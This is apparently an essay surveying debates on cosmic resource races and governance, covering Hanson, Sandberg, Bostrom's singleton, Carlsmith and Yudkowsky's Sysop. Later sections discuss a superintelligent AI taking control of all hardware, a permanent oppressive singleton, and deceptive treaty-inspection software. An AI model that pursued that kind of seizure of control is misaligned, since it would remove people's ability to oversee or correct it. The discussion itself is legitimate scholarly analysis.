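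These figures ignore braking. In *Space races*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Sandberg (2018) calculates how much heavier a probe must be at launch if it carries the fuel to stop. Even with a perfect rocket that turns matter entirely into light, the probe must weigh about 14 times its payload to stop from 0.99 of light speed and about 45 times to stop from 0.999. With this fuel included, the faster trip takes about 11 times as much launch energy as the slower one. A probe on a very long journey might need less fuel to stop, because the expansion of the universe would slow it relative to its destination.

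A probe's speed also has limits that more energy cannot overcome. At these speeds, the thin gas between the stars hits a probe like a beam of radiation. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of 12.2, or about 0.997 of light speed. A metre-long rod with a front of one square centimetre could go up to a γ of 96. Dust grains also limit speed, and heavier shielding can raise that limit only by so much.

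*Relativistic Colonization*, a blog post, describes a more wasteful race. Its probes never stop. They gather matter on the way, copy themselves and carry whole societies that work on going faster. To use stationary matter, they must first accelerate it to their own speed by throwing other matter backwards. The post concludes that individual colonists' incentives would lead them to burn a large share of the reachable resources, perhaps most, as rocket fuel. A commenter objected that going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed takes enormous energy for very little gain, and that a probe flying straight at 0.99 would beat one zigzagging at 0.999 to collect fuel. The post's author agreed that sideways detours would matter a great deal but expected probes on similar routes to keep competing on speed.

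### How much would burn?

Hanson never estimates what fraction of the total resources his colonists would waste. His paper's title suggests nearly all of them, but in his model the colonists leave large amounts unused. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun found that matter around each of them was intercepting less than 1% of its light. Hanson suggests this may be because colonists in a hurry passed by without stopping to build anything that takes as long as a shell of solar collectors.

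A hurried colonist might use very little of a star's light. In the invented example, the colony leaves after 27 years. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so even a colony that caught every ray during its stay would use less than three billionths of the star's lifetime output, leaving the rest for more patient settlers. Hanson mentions that slower waves might follow the first, and one moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much volume by any given date. But much less might be left for them if colonists can turn matter directly into energy, as Sandberg assumes, because they could then use up a star's energy far faster than the star radiates it.

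Even so, Sandberg thinks the search for speed would use only a small part of the resources within reach. By his figures, one solar system's worth of matter and energy could send probes at about 0.96 of light speed to each of the 10¹⁵ stars in a supercluster, with 540 billion tonnes of probe per star. To go faster, colonists would first have to harvest a larger region. But even a Lorentz factor (γ) of 100 million, far faster than a probe of ordinary matter is likely to survive, would take the resources of at most about 100 million solar systems, and around 10²² stars are within reach.

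His other reply is that selection would have little chance to change what colonists want. Hanson's colonists hop between nearby oases, so slight differences in speed build up over thousands of generations. But Sandberg and a colleague had already described how a civilisation could send probes from one solar system directly to every reachable galaxy, and from there to every star, which takes very few generations. The race also has an end, because the universe's expansion puts everything beyond about 15 billion light years out of reach. Hanson's selection effect would still apply if probes could not survive such long flights.

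A related reply is that colonists who want to build good lives could travel as fast as those who only want to expand, and start building when there is nothing left to race for. A probe already has to carry an intelligent control system, star maps and designs for factories, so instructions about what to do afterwards would add almost nothing to its mass. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years, which is far less than the effect of random differences in the route.

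The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses the general form of this argument in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. It is called the strategy-stealing assumption, and it holds that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do until the contest is over. The colonists would need to keep their purpose for billions of years, but that is easier for software than for living things, since error-correcting codes can keep its goals from mutating. The argument is a good answer to the fear that only pure expanders would be left at the end, but it does not reduce the waste, because the good colonists would have to use up as many resources along the way as everyone else.

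Carlsmith also describes a case in which copying might fail. He calls agents "locust-like" if they want to grow and consume as fast as possible and have no further use for what they take. They would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and so might win the race against someone who wanted to keep the galaxy to live in. He says he doesn't know whether physics would give locusts this advantage.

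The limits on speed do not rule out other kinds of waste. Suppose two groups each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, and each group's share of the second equals its share of their total spending on ships. If each spends an amount c, measured in galaxies, a small increase in one group's spending gains it 1/(4c) times as much in return, so each keeps spending more until c reaches a quarter of a galaxy. Each then gets half of the second galaxy, which they could have agreed to without building any ships, and together they have used up a quarter of the resources in both galaxies. This result depends on extra spending always gaining a larger share. That may be false for speed, which has a ceiling, but it might be true for the number of ships.

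Sandberg accepts something close to this. Rivals who have both reached the highest possible speed might launch large numbers of unreliable probes as "lottery tickets", which could use up any amount of resources.

War could also waste resources. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues with about 90% confidence that unchecked competition for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe that squandered humanity's potential. Its reasons are mostly conflict, cruelty and accidents that could spread across many stars, and little of the argument is about fuel. The post also estimates that a star system could hold off an equal attacker with about a fifth of its energy. Conquest would then be rare, but every system would still have to devote resources to constant defence. Hanson and Sandberg likewise assume that conquering an occupied system is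 not worth the resources it would take. Carlsmith is wary of being this confident about a kind of war that nobody has fought.

On these figures, the race for speed would by itself probably use up a small share of the cosmic commons. The larger risk comes from contests in which competitors can always use more resources, such as by building another thousand ships or a bigger arsenal.

### Rules before departure

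As with the ice near the station, the race would end if every star had a secure owner before the first ship left and others respected that ownership. Hanson's model is therefore a good argument for settling in advance who gets what, by auction, equal shares or some other method, but it doesn't show that one body has to run everything afterwards.

An authority would have the same trouble with distance as a treaty. If colonists 1,000 light years away seized the wrong star, a government on Earth would hear of it 1,000 years later, and its ships would take more than another 1,000 years to arrive. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* calls a central galactic authority extremely unlikely unless something can travel faster than light. The colonists would have to carry the rules with them and enforce them on one another, as they do under Hanson's million-year government. Obeying an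 authority would then differ little in practice from keeping an agreement. Bostrom could call either one a singleton, since his definition allows for a shared code without officials.

Hanson thinks that one or two colonists determined to win whatever the consequences might be enough to produce his race, given enough generations. If so, an agreement among almost everyone would fail, and somebody would have to be able to stop every unauthorised launch. That is a strong reason for a single authority over departures. The reason is much weaker if Sandberg is right that settlement needs only a few long jumps, because a defector would get whatever its own ships could reach first but would have few later rounds in which to multiply the advantage. Sandberg also finds that, if each side can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources can always arrive first. A treaty among the groups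 with most of the resources might therefore be enough.

Rival groups would have some time to negotiate. Colonists do better to wait until growth at home slows down, so those who leave early may gain nothing. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises a probe's speed by a billionth of the speed of light. During this period of rapid growth, people at home can also still catch those who break the rules. But a weaker group that expects to lose an open race has a reason to launch early and in secret. The others would therefore need to be able to detect launches, and would do well to offer the weaker group a share worth waiting for.

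Such an offer works only with people who want resources for something. Carlsmith expects coordination to prevent many races that leave everyone worse off, but locusts have no reason to accept a bargain. He considers remedies such as banning the creation of such agents and limiting colonisation and reproduction by force, but he finds these frightening because the same powers could support a tyranny. Solving this part of the problem does require control over which minds come into existence, which property rights alone would not provide.

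A central power would not necessarily be frugal either. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Against the Empire* (2008) that a civilisation organised as an expanding empire would generally burn the cosmic commons in Hanson's sense, and that conquest and arms races would add to the waste. Sandberg warns that bad ground rules could cause as much trouble as having none once colonists are too far apart to coordinate. He cites an argument that most of the value of the universe's resources lies in using them in the very distant future, and that using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰. If so, an authority that kept colonisation orderly but let colonists use up their stars at once could still waste nearly all of that value.

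## Bostrom's singleton that taxes and limits reproduction

Fair rules for claiming stars would not determine who lives around them a million years later. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asks what kinds of mind would hold the resources after a long period of unregulated competition. He calls an agent eudaemonic if it keeps consciousness and the activities people value for their own sake, even when this makes it less efficient. Agents that gave these up might outcompete it, and Bostrom argues that only a singleton could reliably prevent that.

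Bostrom does not predict this outcome. He is arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably go on producing good things because it has produced ever more complex and intelligent life so far. One weakness of this view is that observers exist only on planets where evolution has produced intelligent life. If life died out early on 99.9% of planets, observers on the rest would still look back on a long record of progress. Past progress may also have depended on conditions that are about to end.

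The argument has seven steps:

1. Unregulated competition may favour agents that lack consciousness, or that do nothing but work.
2. If it does, eudaemonic agents will lose out unless somebody intervenes.
3. Whoever intervenes must either prevent the competitors from arising or change the fitness function, which is the rule, set by nature and by institutions, that determines which types of agent multiply.
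4. Prevention would not be enough.
5. Somebody must therefore change the fitness function so that eudaemonic agents can hold their own.
6. A power that did this while it had rivals would fall behind those that did not.
7. Only a singleton, which has no rivals, could therefore keep it up.

Bostrom says we have no strong reason to accept or reject the first step, so the conclusion is only about what people would have to do if that step were true.

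### Two bad outcomes

Bostrom calls his first scenario "the mindless outsourcers". Engineers learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload who seldom does her accounts stops maintaining her own arithmetic module and rents one when she needs it. Later she rents language skills too, and finally she pays an executive module to run her life. Modules built to a common standard earn more because they can work with more partners. An upload who insists on doing her own thinking is less efficient, and over time she is outcompeted by those who outsource theirs.

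The economy might come to consist of modules and huge colonies of modules, some far cleverer than any person but none conscious. Bostrom compares them to corporations, which we value only for what they do for people and close down without regret. A civilisation made up only of such modules could be immensely rich, with nobody to enjoy the wealth. He concedes that human-sized minds might turn out to be the most efficient arrangement, for instance if a mathematics module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. He doesn't argue that the modules would lack consciousness, since his point requires only that they might.

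In his second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy jokes, music, friendship and sport because the underlying dispositions helped their ancestors to reproduce, but those dispositions may not help in future. The fittest worker might be one who toils without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Hanson's lenders, who look for copies willing to work for very little, would also favour such workers.

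Bostrom doubts that apparently useless activities such as wit and poetry would survive among uploads as proof of ability. A peacock's tail works as proof of health because only a healthy peacock can bear the handicap, which makes the tail hard to fake. But many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also prove its abilities more efficiently than a sonnet could, much as lenders today prefer bank statements to Rolex watches. He also notes that some displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth. The point about auditors seems the strongest, because direct inspection would make the displays unnecessary.

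Bostrom would count the result as a disaster even if eudaemonic agents survived in undiminished numbers, safe on their own property, while others took everything else. He thinks this would waste an enormous opportunity, since eudaemonic agents could have put the rest to better use. Someone who cares mainly that good lives continue, and less about how many there are, will find this outcome much easier to accept.

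### Why prevention would not be enough

Preventing random mutations would be easy. An upload could check a copy against the original several times before running it, and engineers could encrypt a self-copying machine so that almost any random change would stop it from working.

But new types can arise without any copying error. People change as they learn and grow up. They might add abilities or combine modules with effects nobody can foresee, or adopt an ideology that promotes reproduction. To rule all this out, a society would have to forbid experiments in how to think and live, and Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable in itself.

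The original population is also a problem, because some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies and gladly give up their leisure to make more. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. An authority could perhaps refuse to upload them, but it would have to predict who would turn out this way, and those it accepted could still change later. He therefore gives prevention, such as a law against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values, only a supporting role.

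### Taxes, subsidies, ownership limits and bans

Societies already affect who multiplies, through their laws, welfare systems and attitudes to children. Bostrom proposes that the authority do so deliberately. He prefers that it tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, with a separate tax code for each of the two types of mind. He considers a ban on outsourcing crude, because outsourcing would be the most efficient way to do many jobs.

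In an invented example, an upload who outsources most of her mind earns $100 a day and one who keeps it whole earns $80. If the two types are equally common, a $10 tax on the first can pay for a $10 subsidy to the second. Both then have $90, and neither can afford to multiply faster than the other. A ban on outsourcing would leave everyone with $80. The tax also still allows outsourcing where it is most useful. If outsourcing adds $50 in a particular job, an upload who does it is still $30 better off after paying the tax and forgoing the subsidy. The authority would have to adjust its rates as the population changed. If only one upload in ten outsourced, equalizing incomes would require an $18 tax on each outsourcer to pay for a $2 subsidy to each of the others.

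If eudaemonic minds can also copy themselves, a subsidy for each one would reward copying, because every new copy would bring in another payment. The scheme would soon run out of money, as would a guaranteed income. The authority therefore could not rely on taxes alone. It would also have to limit copying, or pay each family a fixed sum regardless of its size.

The singleton could also restrict what non-eudaemonic agents may own. For example, a module might be allowed to sell its services but not to buy land or power stations. Such limits would keep resources with eudaemonic agents, even if those agents used them inefficiently. Bostrom does not want to bar other agents from ownership everywhere, because some could make everybody richer. Eudaemonic agents who own a tenth of 100,000 units of energy have ten times as much as if they owned all of 1,000. He would ban outright only the creation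 of the most dangerous types, such as agents with psychopathic tendencies or values unfriendly to humans.

All four instruments require somebody to decide which agents are eudaemonic. Every agent would have a reason to appear eudaemonic if doing so lowered its taxes. Auditors might be able to check a mind against a list of qualifying features, but Bostrom offers no test for consciousness and no procedure for choosing the list. Whoever chose it would decide which kinds of mind could afford to multiply.

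### Would the market do it?

Bostrom has three reasons to doubt the objection that these measures are unnecessary. According to this objection, people who value music and friendship can spend their own money on them, and no government today needs to tax investment to stop people from investing everything they earn. Eudaemonic agents might likewise run efficient businesses and spend the profits on good lives.

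Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could take the owners' property by seizing it in a coup, stealing it bit by bit or persuading governments to pass unfair laws. Each side could steal from the other, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to gain overall. Even perfectly enforced property rights would not protect resources in space that nobody yet owns.

The owners' values might also change. If 1% of eudaemonic agents had non-eudaemonic offspring in each generation and no lineage changed back, half of the original lineages would no longer be eudaemonic after 69 generations. As a partial safeguard, Bostrom suggests a "safety pact", in which an upload copies herself before modifying her own mind and authorises the copy to reverse the change if it judges that she would not have wanted the result.

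His remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they have paid for it. A million people might all want such lives to exist in the distant future, but each spends her money on something else because she sees that her own contribution would make almost no difference. They would all prefer a scheme that made everyone contribute to a conservation fund.

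These are sensible reasons for having a government, but ordinary governments already enforce property rights and tax people to fund public goods. Bostrom needs the sixth step to show that the government must cover the whole world.

### Selection between powers

A single country could tax outsourcing within its borders, but Bostrom argues that selection would then act between countries. Countries that cared only about economic power would grow faster than those that also protected music and leisure, and would eventually marginalise them. Countries that foresaw this might abandon their protective policies long before it happened.

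A simple calculation shows how long this could take. Suppose one power owns 99% of all resources and protects eudaemonic life at the cost of a tenth of its growth rate. Its only rival owns 1% and grows at the full rate. While the rival doubles its resources n times, the larger power doubles its own 0.9n times, so they draw level when

2ⁿ = 99 × 2^(0.9n)

This gives n = 10 × log₂ 99, or about 66 doublings. At one doubling a month, the larger power would lose its lead in five and a half years. This time depends heavily on how much growth the larger power gives up.

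| Growth that the larger power gives up | Rival's doublings before it draws level | Growth of the rival by then |
|---|---|---|
| half | about 13 | about 10,000-fold |
| a tenth | about 66 | about 9 × 10¹⁹-fold |
| a hundredth | about 663 | about 10²⁰⁰-fold |

The last column is a problem for the argument because, as Bostrom himself notes, resources in space can grow only polynomially. Suppose the two powers together start by using the Earth's whole energy budget. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much. If the larger power gives up a tenth of its growth, they will reach the solar system's limit after about 34 of the rival's doublings, when the rival still has only about 10% of the total.

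Beyond the solar system, both powers would grow more slowly. If the rival's resources then grew with the cube of time and the larger power's growth rate stayed a tenth lower, the ratio between them would change only as t^0.3. A rival with 10% after a century of expansion would need roughly 170,000 years to catch up, which would give a government a long time to prepare. If the larger power gave up only a hundredth of its growth, it would still be ahead when no reachable resources were left.

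So selection between powers seriously threatens policies that greatly slow growth, but poses almost no threat to those that slow it only slightly. This is another reason to prefer a well-designed tax to a ban. The calculation assumes that protecting eudaemonic life slows growth permanently. If a power could instead set aside a tenth of its resources once and let the rest grow at full speed, its share would fall only from 99% to about 98.9% and then stay there.

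A power with 99 times its rival's resources could also suspend its policy until it had won, or force the rival to adopt the same taxes. Doing the latter would make it a singleton, so Bostrom's conclusion would hold, but the singleton would arise by conquest.

Bostrom considers what might happen in a general war for resources. When two plant species compete for the same niche, the less efficient one usually dies out. But these agents could form alliances, and if they could scan one another's minds and control their own motives, they might be able to make permanent commitments. Some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a place in the winning coalition early, with guarantees that it could never break. The coalition could then enforce basic laws on all its members, and Bostrom regards it as in effect a singleton. He would rather set one up directly and avoid the war.

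### A society of laws

Perhaps many independent agents could outlaw unlicensed copying without a supreme ruler, as societies now outlaw theft. The police don't catch every thief, but they catch enough to deter most others. If all the agents ran on one network, a dozen sudden extra copies might also be detectable from their use of power and computers.

The comparison with theft is weak because a single successful copier, unlike a single successful thief, might take over the economy. She could also buy her computers legally, run approved programs on them for a year and then switch to copies of herself without using any more power. To be sure of catching her, inspectors would have to know what every computer was doing and whether its hardware reported this accurately. If nanotechnology were advanced enough, they might have to check how everybody's matter was arranged. A society of laws could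 perhaps do this, but its members would be watched about as closely as the subjects of a central authority.

If it succeeded, Bostrom might well call it a singleton, since his broad definition also covers a stable alliance of leading powers. Under this definition, saying that only a singleton could control evolution is close to saying that only a world able to coordinate globally could solve a global coordination problem. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't particularly support creating a central body with tax inspectors.

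A world without a singleton need not be ruthlessly competitive either. Technically Exists' *Outlining the opposite of a singleton* (2018) calls the opposite extreme a "replicator world", in which every independent power cares only about reproducing itself. Such powers would use up any spare resources almost at once and have none left for research. Between the two extremes are worlds with a handful of powers that care about other things. The post points out that the fewer competitors there are, the better the chance that none will be the first to sacrifice a value for an advantage. Three cautious powers are more likely than three million to keep using some resources for concert halls, for example.

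### When competition would not decide the future

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* offers a broader test of the seventh step. It defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Its historical example is farming. Early farmers had worse diets and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land and so had larger populations. When the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, although nobody had decided that humanity should farm.

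Assadi names three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, and a strong advantage for defence. He defines a world government as a body with a monopoly on legitimate force everywhere, a much narrower concept than Bostrom's singleton. He admits that the line between government and coordination is unclear, and is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s.

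Groups can coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them, moved along one place each day and policed the scheme themselves. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But coordination is harder between powers that distrust each other. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war over disputed land, and consider giving it 60% of the land instead of fighting. The weaker country may refuse, because the land would make its opponent even stronger and nothing would stop the opponent from demanding more.

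New technology might help with this. Countries could place large deposits in escrow and forfeit them if they broke the treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it, though they would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the robots. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked innocent but secretly cheated. The winning program let an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so that a country could claim to have dismantled weapons it had kept. He thinks it is too early to be confident that future technology will favour honesty over deception, even between AIs.

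Defence is a different kind of solution because it does not require agreement. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over most good land elsewhere, because for most of that time farmers could not easily reach them by sea. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will likewise isolate groups of galaxies from one another. Until then, a group whose tastes take many resources to satisfy could copy its rivals' strategies, as in the strategy-stealing argument, if its members were willing to wait to indulge them.

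Assadi multiplies probabilities to show how confident an optimist has to be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that no world government will arise, a 60% chance that strong coordination will then be missing too, and a 70% chance that, without either, defence will also be weak. If they believe that competition would decide the future without a world government, strong coordination or strong defence, they must put the chance of an evolutionary future at at least 21%, leaving aside the risk that humanity dies out first. The figures are invented, and Assadi does not argue for any particular ones.

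Most ways of meeting his first two conditions would count as singletons on Bostrom's wide definition. Strong defence would not, so it is the clearest exception to Bostrom's claim that "only a singleton" would do. He could reply that strong defence protects only what eudaemonic agents already hold and leaves the rest to their competitors. Whether that reply succeeds depends on how much the eudaemonic agents secure first and whether a good but smaller future counts as a catastrophe.

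### How likely is a singleton?

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international organisations. Surveillance and reliable lie detection might help a singleton form, and so might a catastrophe, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. Cryptography could make one harder to form. Assadi gives the trend less weight because no state has ever ruled the whole world. He adds that a world government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have ruled for only a small part of the time left to life on Earth.

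In a chapter on multipolar worlds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom returns to the unconscious outsourcers and asks whether maximally efficient work might be fun. He also considers how a singleton could form after several powers had already acquired superintelligent machines. According to a reader's summary of the book, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), a second leap in technology might be large enough to give one power a decisive advantage, or the powers might unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races and share the resources of space. A multipolar world could therefore be a stage on the way to a singleton, and people who preferred a multipolar world because they feared central power would still have to worry about how it ended.

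Some recent writers expect several powers to last much longer. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, considers many competing AIs more probable than a single dominant one. He argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, physical limits slow the growth of hardware, and the leading competitors are closely matched. But he also allows that these AIs might copy themselves until they reached the Malthusian limit set by available energy, and then undergo strong selection. If he is right, this problem is more pressing, and the singleton that Bostrom proposes as a solution would be harder to establish.

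### A bad singleton

Other countries give some protection to people who live under a bad government today. A neighbour may overtake their country, invade it or take in its emigrants. Technology and science developed abroad may reach them, and they can see that people elsewhere live better. Bostrom acknowledges that people under a bad singleton would have none of this protection, because there would be no other countries outside its control.

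He suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep different societies within its borders. Comparing their results would help people discover honest mistakes. It would protect much less against malice, because a tyrant who controlled all the societies could close the ones that made him look bad.

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper written for a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, asks whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. The number affects the odds of a total loss. If each AI independently has a 10% chance of having good values, a single AI that takes over has a 10% chance of being a good ruler. If twenty AIs share power, the chance that at least one is good rises to 88%, and it might be able to bargain for part of the resources. On Bostrom's account, however, a good AI would then face competitors that might outgrow it.

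Trying to create a singleton could also do great harm, especially if one nation tried to impose it on others with real military power. Bostrom replies that resisting a singleton can do harm too. That is true, but it gives the people being conquered little reason to trust the conqueror.

Most seriously, a bad singleton might last forever. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, a state of affairs that can no longer be changed from inside or outside. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind control might allow a singleton to prevent any internal challenge. Assadi adds that AIs could preserve a set of goals almost perfectly, since they need not age or die and their owners could reset them if their goals drifted. He also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that a global totalitarian state could stagnate safely, because no rival would overtake it. Its rulers could avoid all change,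 which is easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten them.

In his paper on evolution, Bostrom describes how a singleton might keep control even over distant colonies. It could give every colonist it sent out a basic desire to obey its laws, require them to pass the desire on, and check more strictly as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. The chance would also have to fall fast enough. If it were 1% in the first generation and fell in inverse proportion to the number of generations, the risks would add up without limit, but if it fell in inverse proportion to the square of that number, they would add up to less than 2% for all time.

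The same method would protect a cruel constitution. This seems to be the deepest difficulty with Bostrom's proposal, because he needs a singleton that nobody inside it can overthrow. If its subjects could replace it at will, a fast-growing population of non-eudaemonic agents might do so too. Otherwise, its founders would have to get everything important right the first time, or leave their successors a lawful way to correct mistakes, one that the wrong agents could not capture.

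Bostrom answers in part that a singleton need not be oppressive. It could permit experiments, for instance, because it could step in later if one turned out badly. He also separates what would ultimately control evolution from what anyone should promote now. He says a singleton would reduce some risks but increase others, including the risk of permanent global oppression, so his paper is not an argument for starting to build one.

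### Hanson's objections to world government

Hanson has criticised world government for years, for reasons that do not all support the same conclusion. In one Overcoming Bias post, he expects people to try a stronger world government fairly soon and to regret it. He thinks it would suffer from what he calls the empire bias, promise more than it could deliver, and inspire less loyalty than nations do because it would have no outside enemy to unite people. The attempt might end with many people vowing never to repeat it. But with no outside threat, the government might also survive despite the harm it did.

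In Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson raises a different worry, that a world government might decay with age. He observes that some systems do, while others keep improving. Programmers add features to large software systems until every part depends on every other, and eventually throw them away and start again. Legal codes also become tangled, older firms grow more slowly and empires fall. But industries with many firms keep innovating, and so do whole biospheres. Hanson asks whether keeping a world government simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. He later updated the post to cite a 2023 paper by Marten Scheffer and colleagues that found signs of ageing in premodern states.

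A singleton could decay and still remain in power. When a firm decays, its customers can go to a newer one, which keeps the industry healthy as its firms age. A decaying singleton would have no newer rival to replace it. However, Hanson's evidence comes from organisations run by people, and Bostrom warns against assuming that a machine singleton would have the vices of a large bureaucracy.

Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* considers the dangers of a world government that works well. Hanson has long advocated futarchy, a system in which people vote on measurable goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He now worries that futarchy might make a world government competent enough to last. If that government's goal were to preserve itself and keep its residents content, it might prevent any rival from arising while the population shrank comfortably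 towards extinction. He calls this the most worrisome scenario and admits that he had missed it. Making Bostrom's singleton more capable may therefore not make it safe.

Hanson thinks that even people who want a world government in the long run should not be eager for the first attempt. They should first learn how to run large organisations better, because a later and better attempt would be more likely to last. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to hurry with at least part of the work. It argues that agreements to share power after AI reaches human-level abilities across the board are feasible only if people work on them beforehand, because a side that is clearly ahead has much less reason to share.

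These two pieces of advice conflict only if an agreement has to create a world government at once. Rival powers could promise in advance to share their gains and let each other verify it, and leave most questions about permanent institutions for later. Assadi also suggests that coordination among several powers may be a more promising goal than a world government. Such an agreement would not yet control evolution, and it would fail if copying became cheap before the parties had decided how to limit it. But the parties could still correct a mistake in the agreement, which might be impossible under the singleton Bostrom describes.

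## Yudkowsky's Sysop: an AI that allocates matter and computation

Under Bostrom's taxes and bans, people could still break the law and hope not to be caught. Between 2000 and 2002, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, argued about an authority that could make some crimes impossible instead of punishing them. Yudkowsky called it the Sysop, an old abbreviation for the system operator of a shared computer. It would be a superintelligent AI that controlled the matter and hardware on which everyone else lived. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) mentions an AI acting as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system.

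### A noncoercive world government

Bostrom (1998) had suggested something similar while he was still looking for a good definition of a singleton. He wrote that a singleton could contain many independent minds and adopt almost any goal, such as letting humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion. McCluskey (1998) replied that the right name for this was "noncoercive world government". He thought the words sounded odd together because it was difficult to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires at once.

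Bostrom answered that a singleton could, for example, arrange a world of uploads so that they were physically unable to harm one another, steal, or forcibly stop others from joining a community of their choice. Hanson (1998) thought this was what economists call Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

The Sysop would usually do what citizens asked, but would refuse any request that used another person's property without consent. In a June 2002 post, Yudkowsky says that someone who pointed a gun at him would get an "API error", the message a program receives when it makes a request the operating system does not allow. He sees no moral difference between this and threatening the gunman with life in prison, except that the error works better and involves no threat of retribution. He adds that the scenario assumes an AI can gain control of the hardware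 and that it would be ethical to do so.

Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what people build on top of it (Atkins 2001). Under the Sysop, citizens could still handle dangerous technologies but not use them against anyone.

Yudkowsky argued in May 2002 that people would be freer under this arrangement than if they all had to seize matter quickly and then spend every minute defending it. But protecting property does not settle who should own what. Wei Dai, another member of the list, proposed discussing how a Sysop should allocate resources among its "users". Eugen Leitl (2002) asked in response what resources a Sysop would need to run, and he and Yudkowsky argued about that instead.

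### A minimum for every child

Yudkowsky made one proposal about allocation, in September 2000. Samantha Atkins, who expected most physical goods on Earth to be abundant within four or five decades, had written on the list about a future "abundance mode". Leitl asked how long it could last, since the solar system doesn't contain that many atoms. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Transparency and IP*, sided with Leitl. He wrote that if minds ran a million or a billion times faster than today and some still wanted to reproduce, they might use up the solar system's resources within the first few hours.

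Yudkowsky suggested that the Sysop should let people create a child only if the child had enough computing resources to run a mind of reasonable size at a reasonable speed until the Big Crunch, a possible future collapse of the universe. Living standards would then never fall unacceptably, however fast people reproduced.

Samantha Atkins replied the next day that people with many other interesting things to do would have fewer children. She added that physical processes would limit reproduction however fast an AI could think, so nobody could produce trillions of humans in a few hours. She doubted that a Sysop could settle people's conflicts without having lived as one of them. Yudkowsky answered that humans need sympathy to understand emotions, but an AI could simulate them.

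Leitl agreed with her that copying would be much faster than turning matter into new hardware, but said digital beings could still overgrow the Earth's surface in days or weeks. Travel between stars takes a lot of resources, so most of them would have to stay and compete for what was there. Neither he nor Samantha Atkins disputed the minimum itself.

A family could still grow until each member had only the minimum resources. In 2002, Yudkowsky used a figure of 10⁵² bytes for the computing capacity of the solar system. Divided equally among the roughly six billion people then alive, that is about 10⁴² bytes each. If the Sysop required 10¹⁷ bytes for every mind (an invented figure), one citizen's family could grow 10²⁵-fold, which takes about 83 doublings.

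| Minimum per mind | Largest family one citizen could found | Doublings | Time at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ bytes | 10²⁵ | about 83 | about 7 years |
| 10²⁰ bytes | 10²² | about 73 | about 6 years |
| 10³⁰ bytes | 10¹² | about 40 | just over 3 years |
| 10⁴⁰ bytes | 100 | about 7 | about 7 months |

Raising the minimum a thousandfold prevents only about ten doublings of the population, but leaves each mind with a thousand times as much at the end. The rule therefore protects living standards, which is all Yudkowsky claimed for it, much better than it limits the number of minds. An authority that also wanted to limit the population would have to set the minimum very high or add a separate rule.

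Parents would have to give their children resources from their own share, so having many children would not reduce their neighbours' shares. The rule would also forbid much of the lending in Hanson's upload economy, where a copy can begin life in debt.

It would need some additions, though. If a child could return her endowment, her parents could use the same resources to qualify for a second child and then a third, so the Sysop would have to stop people from giving away, selling or gambling the minimum. It would also have to choose an end date, because no finite store of energy can run a mind at a steady speed forever and the universe may never end in a Big Crunch. Astronomers have good evidence that its expansion is accelerating.

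McCluskey's objection has some merit here. A parent who creates a poor child on her own hardware takes nothing from her neighbours, so a Sysop that only protected property would have to let her do it. The best defence of the minimum is that the child is a person and cannot agree to the terms before she exists. Even so, a Sysop that enforced the minimum would be restricting what people may do with their own property.

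### The cost of watching everyone

Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, argued that a ruling AI would have to handle about as much information as the rest of society. Whenever anything else became more complex, the ruler would have to keep ahead of it, so society would have to either limit growth or spend most of its resources monitoring itself. He also expected some threats to be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation could determine whether they were dangerous.

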